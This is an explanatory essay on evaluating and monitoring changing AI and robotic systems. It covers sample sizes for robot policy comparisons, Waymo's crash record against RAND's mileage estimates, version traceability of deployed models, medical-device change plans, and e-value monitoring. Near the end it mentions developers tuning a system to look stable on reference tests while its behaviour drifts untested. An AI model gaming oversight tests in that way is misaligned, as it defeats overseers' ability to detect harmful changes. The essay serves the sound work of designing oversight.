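*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)).

Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a policy whose score is one point higher than another's should win about 73% of the time. The model doesn't account for task difficulty, even though very easy or very hard tasks give little evidence of which policy is better. RoboArena's version also estimates task difficulty, using only the preferences.

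The study collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. After each one, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, which made 4,284 trials and provided a reference ranking. RoboArena's ranking matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference somewhat favored RoboArena because it came from the same scenes and evaluators as the RoboArena comparisons.

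RoboArena has other gaps as a safety test. Evaluators sometimes preferred a policy because it moved faster or more confidently, which is undesirable near a child. A trained evaluator also checks each new policy before the other laboratories receive it, so the most dangerous ones should never reach the comparison. Because everything changes from one pair to the next, it is hard to isolate how a single change, such as moving the camera, affects performance.

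### How little 20 trials settle

Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new policy 20 times each, and the new one succeeds 16 times and the old one 12. The observed rates are 80% and 60%, which looks like a clear improvement. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, is

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of trials, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 58% to 92% for the new policy and from 39% to 78% for the old one.

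Overlapping intervals don't by themselves prove that a difference is due to chance, so it helps to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. If both policies had a true success rate of 70%, a gap of four or more successes would still appear in more than a fifth of such experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 80%, the evaluator would need about 80 trials of each policy. Detecting a difference between 75% and 80% with the same chance would take about 1,100 trials of each.

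Simulation can reduce this number if the evaluator runs the same scenes in simulation and in physical trials. These matched trials show the simulator's error, which the evaluator can use to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated trials. If the outcomes of matched trials have a correlation of ρ, this can reduce the number of physical trials by a share of up to ρ², or a quarter when ρ is 0.5. SIMPLER's correlation of 0.924 can't be used as ρ because it was calculated from the average success rates of policies, not the outcomes of individual trials.

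### Stopping early without cheating

Ordinary significance tests are valid only if the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance, so they don't allow an evaluator who sees 16 and 12 successes to run a few more trials and test again. If someone applies a 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of finding a difference between two equally good policies rises to about 19%.

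*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets evaluators check the results after every pair of trials. The evaluator first chooses an error limit α and the largest number of trials per policy, *N*. Before the experiment starts, software works out whether to declare a winner or continue for every possible combination of the two policies' success counts and the number of trials so far.

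To do this, it spends the allowed error evenly over the trials. With a 5% limit and at most 50 trials per policy, each step may add 0.1%. At step *n*, the software marks as many combinations as possible as stopping points, as long as

*P*(the new policy has wrongly won by step *n*) ≤ *n*α/*N*

for equally good policies, whatever their shared success rate. The total can't exceed α however often the evaluator looks.

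The table shows how many real-robot trials STEP needed for each policy, with a 5% error limit and a maximum equal to the number of trials available.

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials available | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
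| Putting a carrot on a plate, two amounts of clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

Large differences between policies showed up early enough that the evaluators could have skipped more than half of the trials. For the carrot tasks, 100 trials of each policy weren't enough, and STEP correctly gave no winner. Setting a higher maximum number of trials delays the decision only slightly. When Snyder and colleagues raised the maximum for the towel task from 50 to 500, the decision came after 23 trials instead of 19. An alternative method, SAVI, needs no maximum, but it usually takes longer to separate policies that perform similarly.

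Early stopping tends to exaggerate the size of a difference, because a test is more likely to stop during a lucky run. An evaluator who needs the success rate itself should keep running trials after the verdict. The verdict also applies only to the conditions tested. The towel experiment used five starting positions ten times each, so a robot that wins on those five could still do worse from another position.

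### Why deaths need hundreds of millions of miles

The most important failures in cars are so rare that even a large physical trial may contain none. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the consequences in 2016 for RAND, a US research institute, starting from the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−λ*n*). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be at most 5% at the human rate:

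*n* = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

The rule of three also applies here, with miles in place of trials. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes the report's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required miles.

The calculation assumes no deaths, but even a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. After one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 578 million. Proving that a fleet is *better* than human drivers takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, and criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

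Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes would lower the human rate and raise the required mileage by about 9%, to 300 million miles.

### What Waymo's record shows

The driverless taxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. RAND's test also requires that there be no deaths, so the mileage alone doesn't show that Waymo has passed. Waymo includes deaths in a category called "serious injury or worse" and gives no separate result for them, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. The national rate would give only about three deaths over that distance.

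The results are much clearer for types of crash that happen more often. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
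| Airbag in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Chance can't plausibly explain these gaps. With three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the underlying number reaches about nine, far below 58. The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

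Deaths will have fallen by a similar amount only if the fleet's serious crashes kill people about as often as human drivers' crashes do. A system could prevent most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that causes a terrible one. Waymo has some evidence from simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it took the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the role of the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the accuracy of Waymo's own simulator.

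### Compared with whom, and where?

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash rates per mile also depend on the benchmark, the place and the driving conditions, so dividing crashes by miles isn't enough to make a comparison valid. Waymo's benchmark covers all human drivers of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties. Because this includes drunk drivers and old cars, the comparison measures the effect of replacing average driving, not whether the software is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

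Comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars, rather than with all drivers, changes the result little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest vehicles. The insurer Swiss Re led the study but worked with Waymo. The same paper describes a comparison by Chen and Shladover with Uber drivers in San Francisco, whose work is more like a robotaxi's. Waymo says no public data exist to compare it with ride-hailing drivers across the full range of crash types.

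The human rate of injury crashes varies widely by location. In Waymo's benchmark, it is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in either city. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but can't adjust for the time of day. None of its five cities has much snow.

Local results can also look more conclusive than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities, but the evidence is very different in each.

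| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | about 10 | under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | about 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | about 1.9 | 15% |

An average human driver would have had a fair chance of matching Waymo's perfect record in Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives even weaker evidence, repeating an earlier Waymo statement that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes there.

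Counting rules can also distort a comparison. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the second rate is the right comparison. RAND's deaths per mile have the same problem. Many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, so RAND's test is too strict for a single fleet.

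Many crashes by human drivers are also never reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo chose the methods and its staff wrote much of the research behind them, but outsiders can check the numbers. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifiers of the crashes it counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) independently compares automated and human driving using only public data. Another independent study, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), examines California's records for driverless and supervised cars from December 2020 to November 2024. Incidents per million miles fell over that period, but the decline was not statistically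 significant (*p* = 0.274), so it doesn't establish that the cars were getting safer.

### Do miles driven by old software count?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover every software and hardware release. The fleet is growing so fast that about 51 million of those miles date from the last three months. Waymo defends pooling them because smaller groups would give less certain results, and points out that safety researchers routinely combine data on different manufacturers' emergency brakes. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far. Waymo agrees that whether a new release is safe is a separate question, which it answers with other tests before release.

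A safety record pooled across releases could easily hide a bad update. If a new release were as dangerous as an average human driver, one would expect about two serious crashes in 10 million miles, with a 12% chance of none. Two crashes or none would barely change the pooled total.

The alternative is to start counting again with each release. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so if the whole fleet used one release, it could drive about 14 million miles in less than a month. Going that far without a serious crash would show that the release was better than human drivers on that measure. To show the same for deaths, the fleet would have to keep the same software for well over a year, so restarting the count with each release is realistic for injuries but not for deaths.

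An assessor can count the miles driven before an update in part, giving them more weight when there is more reason to trust the update. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to road testing. The assessor states a few beliefs that other evidence can justify, then uses the method to find the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to cover software updates and operation in new places by adding a belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

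A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old software had at most a tenth of the human death rate, and 90% sure that the update made it no worse. The assessor can then be at least 85% sure that the new software also has at most a tenth of the human rate, since the two doubts add up to at most 15%. In the most pessimistic case, the remaining 15% sits just above the human rate. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the new software is no worse than human drivers are

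(0.85/0.15) × e^(0.9λ*n*),

where λ is the human rate. They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 123 million miles, less than half of RAND's figure.

If the assessor is only 50% sure about the update, the same calculation requires about 320 million miles, so the old record does not reduce the miles needed. The value of the old miles depends on how well the assessor understands the change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) expresses doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough to use data from earlier versions. That seems too pessimistic for a change to the passenger screen, but it is a serious objection when a developer retrains the network that controls when the vehicle brakes. Running both versions through the same simulated scenes can help, provided the simulator reproduces the crashes that matter.

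*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats a new city or season much like a software update, because both can make past evidence less relevant. Developers can limit the risk by letting a new version drive only a little at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for this called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe driving justifies a somewhat larger next stage.

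All of this is harder for robots that keep learning. Waymo's cars can collect millions of miles of data on one release, but a household robot that updates its weights every night collects only a day of data on each version.

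## Deciding which changes require a new test

A household robot that updates its weights every night would need 365 safety evaluations a year if every change required one. Few developers could afford that, so someone has to decide in advance which changes need only a quick check and which need a full test. That decision depends on knowing exactly which system passed the last test, which outsiders usually can't find out.

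### Knowing which system was tested

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them for other companies. The paper looked for a chain of custody, a record that connects a published safety evaluation to the system people use. This record requires the developer to name the exact version it tested, let users see which version is answering them, and explain which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 met the full standard.

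The paper also reports direct tests of some systems, in which behaviour varied between services offering DeepSeek V3, between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated testing. Without a chain of custody, outsiders cannot tell whether a new model, a filter or a setting caused the differences.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) audited nine developers and seven hosts to see where published test results can't be traced to the model customers use. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Programmers can request dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the document doesn't identify which one produced the results. Anthropic came closest to making its results fully traceable because it names a fixed version that customers can request. Even so, outsiders have only the company's word that the weights, system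 instructions and filters behind that name are the ones it tested.

A model's name can also stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over 19 months. Two companies can serve the same model differently, as when Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply. A forum post, *The name is not the model*, compares two ways of accessing the same model. About one refusal in ten through one of them cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged instructions, while none did through the other. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of software may have added it, and a customer can't tell which.

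These audits measure what companies publish, so they don't show that developers lose track of versions internally or neglect testing. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results. But outsiders can't easily supply the missing information with their own tests, because six of the nine have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

An unclear version history can also undermine an investigation. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), regulators dealing with xAI's chatbot Grok in late 2025 couldn't tell for certain which version had produced harmful outputs and which was meant to fix them. Without stable version names, auditors have to retest on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or assume that any conversation may be with an untested system.

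The technical problem of detecting changes is partly solved. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from its files. Changing even one character in the files changes the hash, so an evaluator who recorded it can later confirm that the files are identical. For an assistant that learns, the record would also need a hash of each user's stored memory, and of the weights if these differ between customers.

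A hash can show that a system has changed since it was tested, but not whether the change matters. A saved note about a user's favourite font changes the hash as completely as a note giving the assistant permission to attack servers. The developer therefore still needs a rule for how to respond to a change.

### Retesting the parts that didn't change

Updating one component can break another that hasn't changed. Many developers filter requests with a small safety classifier that reads embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. If the developer trains the classifier on one model's embeddings and then updates the model, the same sentence may produce slightly different numbers.

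Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this by shifting embeddings by about one degree. The classifiers' ROC-AUC, the probability of ranking a random harmful example above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Their average confidence fell by only 14%, and they made 72% of their errors with high confidence, so a developer monitoring confidence could easily have missed the failure.

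The shifts were artificial, and a real update might do less damage. But the result is a good reason to choose what to retest by checking which components depend on the one that changed. If the main model changes, the developer should retest the filter that uses its embeddings, even if the filter's own files are the same.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have dealt with updates to approved products for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This rule suits a redesigned hip implant better than software that could improve every month. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

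The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, or change plan. The manufacturer submits it with the device, and the agency reviews both together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For software that detects a lung disease, these might contain the following:

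- **Description of modifications:** the manufacturer may retrain the software on scans from new types of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** the manufacturer collects the scans in a specified way, retrains the software, and tests it on patients whose scans it hasn't used for training. It releases the update only if the software still detects a stated share of cases.
- **Impact assessment:** retraining could help patients at hospitals with new scanners but make the software worse on old ones, so the protocol tests both groups.

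A manufacturer can release an update that follows the plan without asking FDA again. Releasing software that fails the test would deviate from the plan and generally make the device illegal to sell. A manufacturer also can't use a plan about scanners to justify a new medical purpose. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says that a plan under FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning.

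Fibresolve, an authorized device with such a plan, reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 when these are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

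Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 cases and gave 26 false alarms, while version 1 detected 34 and gave 29. These differences are too small to show that version 2 is better, but the plan required only that the update meet the original device's targets and lose less than 10 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of cases detected) and of specificity (the share of patients without the disease who got a healthy result). The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed comfortably.

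A 10-point allowance is generous for a device that detects only 41% of cases. If each version only had to come within 10 points of the last, sensitivity could fall to just over 21% in two updates, but the researchers also tested against fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer, and the full details of the model are proprietary.

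### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use change plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found that 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. Public information about these plans was often incomplete. Only 72% reported a list of modifications, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment.

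The guidance covers devices whose software changes the model automatically, which the agency calls continuous learning. But the published count doesn't separate these from devices that the manufacturer retrains occasionally, so it doesn't show whether any authorized device learns while in use. Fibresolve doesn't learn in use, because its manufacturer made one planned change, tested it and locked the new version. Change plans have shown that a regulator can approve an update in advance, but there is little public evidence of how they work when a device is updated every night.

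In principle, a plan could cover nightly updates by approving the procedure instead of each new version. The manufacturer would specify what the device may learn from, which tests it must pass before each update and when it must return to an earlier version. Such a plan is difficult to write for a general-purpose assistant. A manufacturer can list the ways a lung scanner should improve, but much of the appeal of an assistant that learns is that it will pick up things its developer didn't foresee.

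### Rules in Europe, on the road and in the air

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, though its requirements for medical AI don't yet apply. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

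The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. An assessor could check a definition such as "The system will retrain monthly on hospital scans and keep the update only if it detects at least 90% of tumours." But "The system will improve through user feedback" would cover almost any change, including one that made the system stop refusing harmful requests. If assessors accepted the vaguer wording, the exception would remove most of the protection a new assessment is supposed to give.

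Vehicle rules put more weight on identifying versions. UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. They must track versions and assess whether each update affects anything the authorities approved. An update to the music player might not need further approval, but one that changes the brakes could. If a car learned continuously, someone would have to assess each update this way or agree on limits beforehand.

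Aviation guidance has been more cautious about learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covered models that are frozen at approval and excluded online learning. This avoids the problem of changing weights but provides no method for approving a system that needs to change.

Developers of general-purpose models mostly tie new tests to new releases. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers document substantial re-evaluation for major releases. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes testing a candidate model under conditions as close as possible to real use. This helps when there is a candidate to test, but testing only at major releases would miss a new filter or a different set of tools that the developer didn't count as a major release, as well as everything an assistant learns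 between releases.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer lets a coding assistant update itself as long as each update lowers its refusal rate on harmful requests by no more than 0.5 percentage points. If the rate starts at 98% and 20 updates each use the full allowance, every update passes, but the rate falls to 88%. The assistant then complies with 12 harmful requests in 100 instead of two.

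The developer can prevent this with a second limit. Let *R*ₙ be the refusal rate, in percent, after update *n*, and *R*₀ the rate in the original evaluation. An update goes live only if

*R*ₙ ≥ *R*ₙ₋₁ − 0.5 and *R*ₙ ≥ *R*₀ − 2.

The first four updates could still take the rate down to 96%, but the fifth would fail. Comparing each update with the previous version is still useful because it catches a sudden drop before the total drop reaches two points.

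A reliable comparison with the original also takes fewer test requests. With separate samples of harmful requests for each version, a tester needs about 14,000 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 97.5%, but only about 1,100 for a fall to 96%. A developer who tests each update on 1,000 requests would usually miss a half-point loss, but could easily detect the 10-point loss after 20 updates by comparing the latest version with the first.

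Using the same requests for every version gives more information. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between consecutive versions. If *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering or refusing, the measure is

*D*(*t*, *t* + 1) = *P*[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on the same 1,000 requests before and after an update. The updated assistant answers 20 requests that it used to refuse, and refuses 20 that it used to answer. Its refusal rate is unchanged, but *D* is 4%. The update may have corrected 40 mistakes, but the developer can inspect those 40 requests to check.

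These changes can accumulate in the same way as the losses in refusals. If the outcome for a request differs between the original and version *n*, it must have changed during at least one update, so

*D*(0, *n*) ≤ *D*(0, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + … + *D*(*n* − 1, *n*).

If each update changes at most 0.5% of outcomes, 20 updates together change at most 10%. The true figure could be much lower, since a later update may reverse an earlier change. A developer who has kept the original outcomes can measure *D*(0, *n*) directly without running any more tests.

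The measure doesn't detect changes within an outcome. If an assistant still answers a programming request but now writes code with a security hole, *D* doesn't change, so *RADE* recommends scoring the answers as well. It also recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, to compare versions, and on a fresh set that the assistant can't have memorized.

After a full new evaluation, a developer can reasonably measure later changes from the version that passed instead of the original baseline. US medical device law has a similar rule. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the existing device as authorized, before any changes made under a change plan. According to the FDA, the changed version can serve as the comparison only after it has received its own clearance.

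### Choosing what to limit

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests drift bounds, which would require a learning system to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state. Moving too far would trigger a new evaluation. He also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the system learned and separating the parts responsible for safety from those that learn. He acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

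Whether a change requires a new test depends heavily on how the change is measured. The size of the change in the weights is easy to compute but can be a poor guide to behaviour. For example, GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model changed very few weights but greatly improved the small model's mathematics score. A limit on the number of changed weights could have allowed that edit without a new test. Limits on changes in behaviour are more meaningful, though they cover only the behaviour that someone tests.

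The next update can also push a system past a limit it meets today. Bakman and colleagues proved that a system's answers before an update can't rule this out, so the developer has to check the updated copy before anyone uses it. An alarm that goes off after the update is live protects only later users.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence. The table omits their numerical thresholds, which are only illustrative.

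| Trigger | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability appears | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Updated documentation |
| Component | The developer changes the system instructions, a filter, the search system or the available tools | An entry in a log, disclosed within a fixed period |

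This scheme is more precise than requiring a new test after any "material" change. It would also disclose changes that leave the weights the same. But a developer can't know that refusals have changed significantly without testing, so the scheme needs a short safety test after every change to decide whether a long one is necessary. The result on safety classifiers suggests that some component changes should require a retest as well as a log entry.

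Stored memory is hard to place in the table because logging every saved note as a component change would produce millions of entries that nobody would read. It would make more sense to treat changes to the memory *mechanism*, such as retrieving nine notes for each request instead of three, as component changes, and to use behavioural tests for the effects of the notes. The developer could run these tests on a sample of copies, with extra tests for any copy that gains access to something sensitive, such as a bank account.

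Any published threshold also gives developers a target. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a company could tune its system to stay stable on the reference tests while its behavior changes in ways those tests don't measure. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, which would make this harder but not impossible.

### When a check blocks a useful correction

A strict check before each update works only if it can distinguish good updates from bad ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, the September 2026 study behind EvoPathBench, tested this on agents that trade in simulated markets and write down what they learn. After each round of trading, the agent proposed several new versions of its written skills, and an acceptance rule either saved one or kept the old version. The researchers then tested every proposal on market episodes that had not been used in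 the decision.

They compared an open rule with one that had safeguards, which required an improvement and limited how much performance could fall on earlier cases.

| | Open rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between validation and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Share of accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
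| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, but validation was no better at predicting results on unseen episodes. Most of the added stability came from accepting far fewer updates. This still seems to have been worthwhile in the experiment, because agents with safeguards did better on average on both familiar and unfamiliar episodes, lost less of what they had learned, and adapted better when the market's rules changed.

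When the agent gave the acceptance rule four versions to choose from instead of one, the best proposal was better, but performance on unfamiliar episodes got worse. With more proposals, one is more likely to do well in validation by luck or by fitting the validation cases too closely.

A safeguard can block a correction. In one example, the market had changed so that an old trading rule no longer worked. A proposed update raised the agent's score on the new task by 12.1 but lowered its average score on earlier tasks by 2.9. The safeguard accepted an update only if fewer than a quarter of the validation cases got worse. Judging from the published averages, there were only four cases, so one worse result was enough to reject the update. Yet an agent that correctly abandons an obsolete rule would be expected to lose some performance on the earlier tasks.

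Removing the safeguard would not have helped here. The proposal with the highest overall average did well on the earlier tasks but lowered the score on the new one by 8.9, and a rule based only on the average would have accepted it. A rule based only on the two most recent tasks would have selected the useful correction, but it could also let an agent forget things that are still true.

With a larger validation set, each result would matter less, and repeated runs would reduce the noise. The researchers ran one saved skill 50 times on the same familiar episode. In 43 runs it beat an agent that doesn't learn, and in seven it did worse, so a single run would have given the wrong impression 14% of the time. But repeating familiar cases doesn't make them representative. On an unfamiliar episode, the same skill did worse than the agent that doesn't learn in 48 of 50 runs.

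The study measured trading performance over five rounds of learning, so its error rates don't apply directly to refusals or robots. But the same trade-off is likely to appear wherever people check updates. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to slow down near wheelchairs and therefore misses its packing-speed target. A check that treats every lower score as a regression would block the update and leave the robot moving too fast around people.

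Developers can reduce this burden by deciding beforehand which results an update must preserve. The robot's limit on contact force should hold for every version, while its packing speed can fall if there is a good reason. Developers should also be able to remove an obsolete test, but the person who removes it should record why and shouldn't be the one whose update it is blocking. When a check rejects an update that fixes a known danger, the developer can send the update to a person for review and restrict the robot in the meantime, for example by lowering its top speed.

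## Monitoring a system in use and acting on what is found

A check before an update covers only what the developer thought to test. If no test included a doorway, a warehouse robot could pass every check and then learn a shortcut through a doorway that people use. Someone has to watch the robot at work to notice this, and that person needs the authority to stop the robot.

### The parts of a working programme

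Suppose 100,000 copies of a coding assistant are learning from their users. Every week, the developer picks 100 at random, duplicates them, switches off learning in the duplicates and runs the release tests on them. The results are easy to compare from week to week, but the test requests are artificial, so reviewers also read a random sample of real sessions. Users and staff also have a simple way to report incidents. They report only what they notice, but their reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had a test for.

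Small random samples usually miss rare harms. If one session in 10,000 does serious harm, a reviewer who reads 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. An automatic classifier can search all the sessions, but most of its warnings will be wrong. If it flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, then in a million sessions it flags 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one warning in 100 is real. The developer still needs the random sample, because reading only flagged sessions never shows what the classifier misses.

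The developer should write down the alarm limits before any results come in, when nobody has a reason to argue about them. For example, it might pause learning in every copy if the average harmful-compliance rate is clearly above 2%. It might also suspend any single copy with a rate above 10%, since one bad copy barely moves the average. A confirmed leak of a customer's password could be enough by itself to trigger a pause.

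One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, must be able to stop the assistant from learning, restore an earlier version or withdraw it altogether. That person shouldn't need permission from the team whose work this would delay. Stopping the learning only prevents further change, so a version that is already dangerous must also be replaced or withdrawn. This process should be rehearsed, because it can be slow even when everyone agrees. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

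### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

Suppose each weekly test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The developer should expect two or three false alarms a year. Each may interrupt learning for days, and staff who have seen several may ignore the next alarm, which could be real.

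Raising the weekly alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. Suppose the tolerated harmful-compliance rate is 2% and the developer sends 100 harmful requests a week. An alarm at five or more harmful answers goes off by chance in about 5% of weeks. Raising the threshold to eight cuts this to about 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year just under 5%. But if the true rate rises to 6%, the chance of catching it in any one week falls from 72% to 25%. The yearly figure assumes exactly 52 tests, so it no longer holds if someone runs an extra one.

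The STEP method for comparing robots lets the evaluator check results repeatedly as trials accumulate, but it requires setting a maximum number of trials in advance, and a system in use has no obvious last trial.

### Evidence that stays valid under constant checking

An e-value is a non-negative number that a tester calculates from data and that averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. A large e-value is therefore evidence of a problem. If nothing is wrong, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, by Markov's inequality.

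The tester can also multiply e-values from successive weeks, *E*ₜ = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₜ, as long as each new factor averages at most 1 whatever happened before. A result known as Ville's inequality then gives

*P*(*E*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α

if nothing is wrong. For a 5% limit, the rule is to raise the alarm when the product reaches 20. The 5% covers the whole life of the test, however often anyone looks.

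Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets, at fair or worse odds, that the assistant has deteriorated. If it hasn't, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

For the coding assistant, suppose the developer tolerates a rate of 2% and wants to catch a rise to 6%. Each week, it sends one new harmful request to each of 100 randomly chosen duplicates. A harmful answer is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, so it multiplies the gambler's money by 0.06/0.02 = 3. A safe answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. At a true rate of 2%, the average factor is

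0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1,

and at lower rates it is below 1.

| Week | Harmful answers out of 100 | Factor for the week | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 14.5 | 32 |

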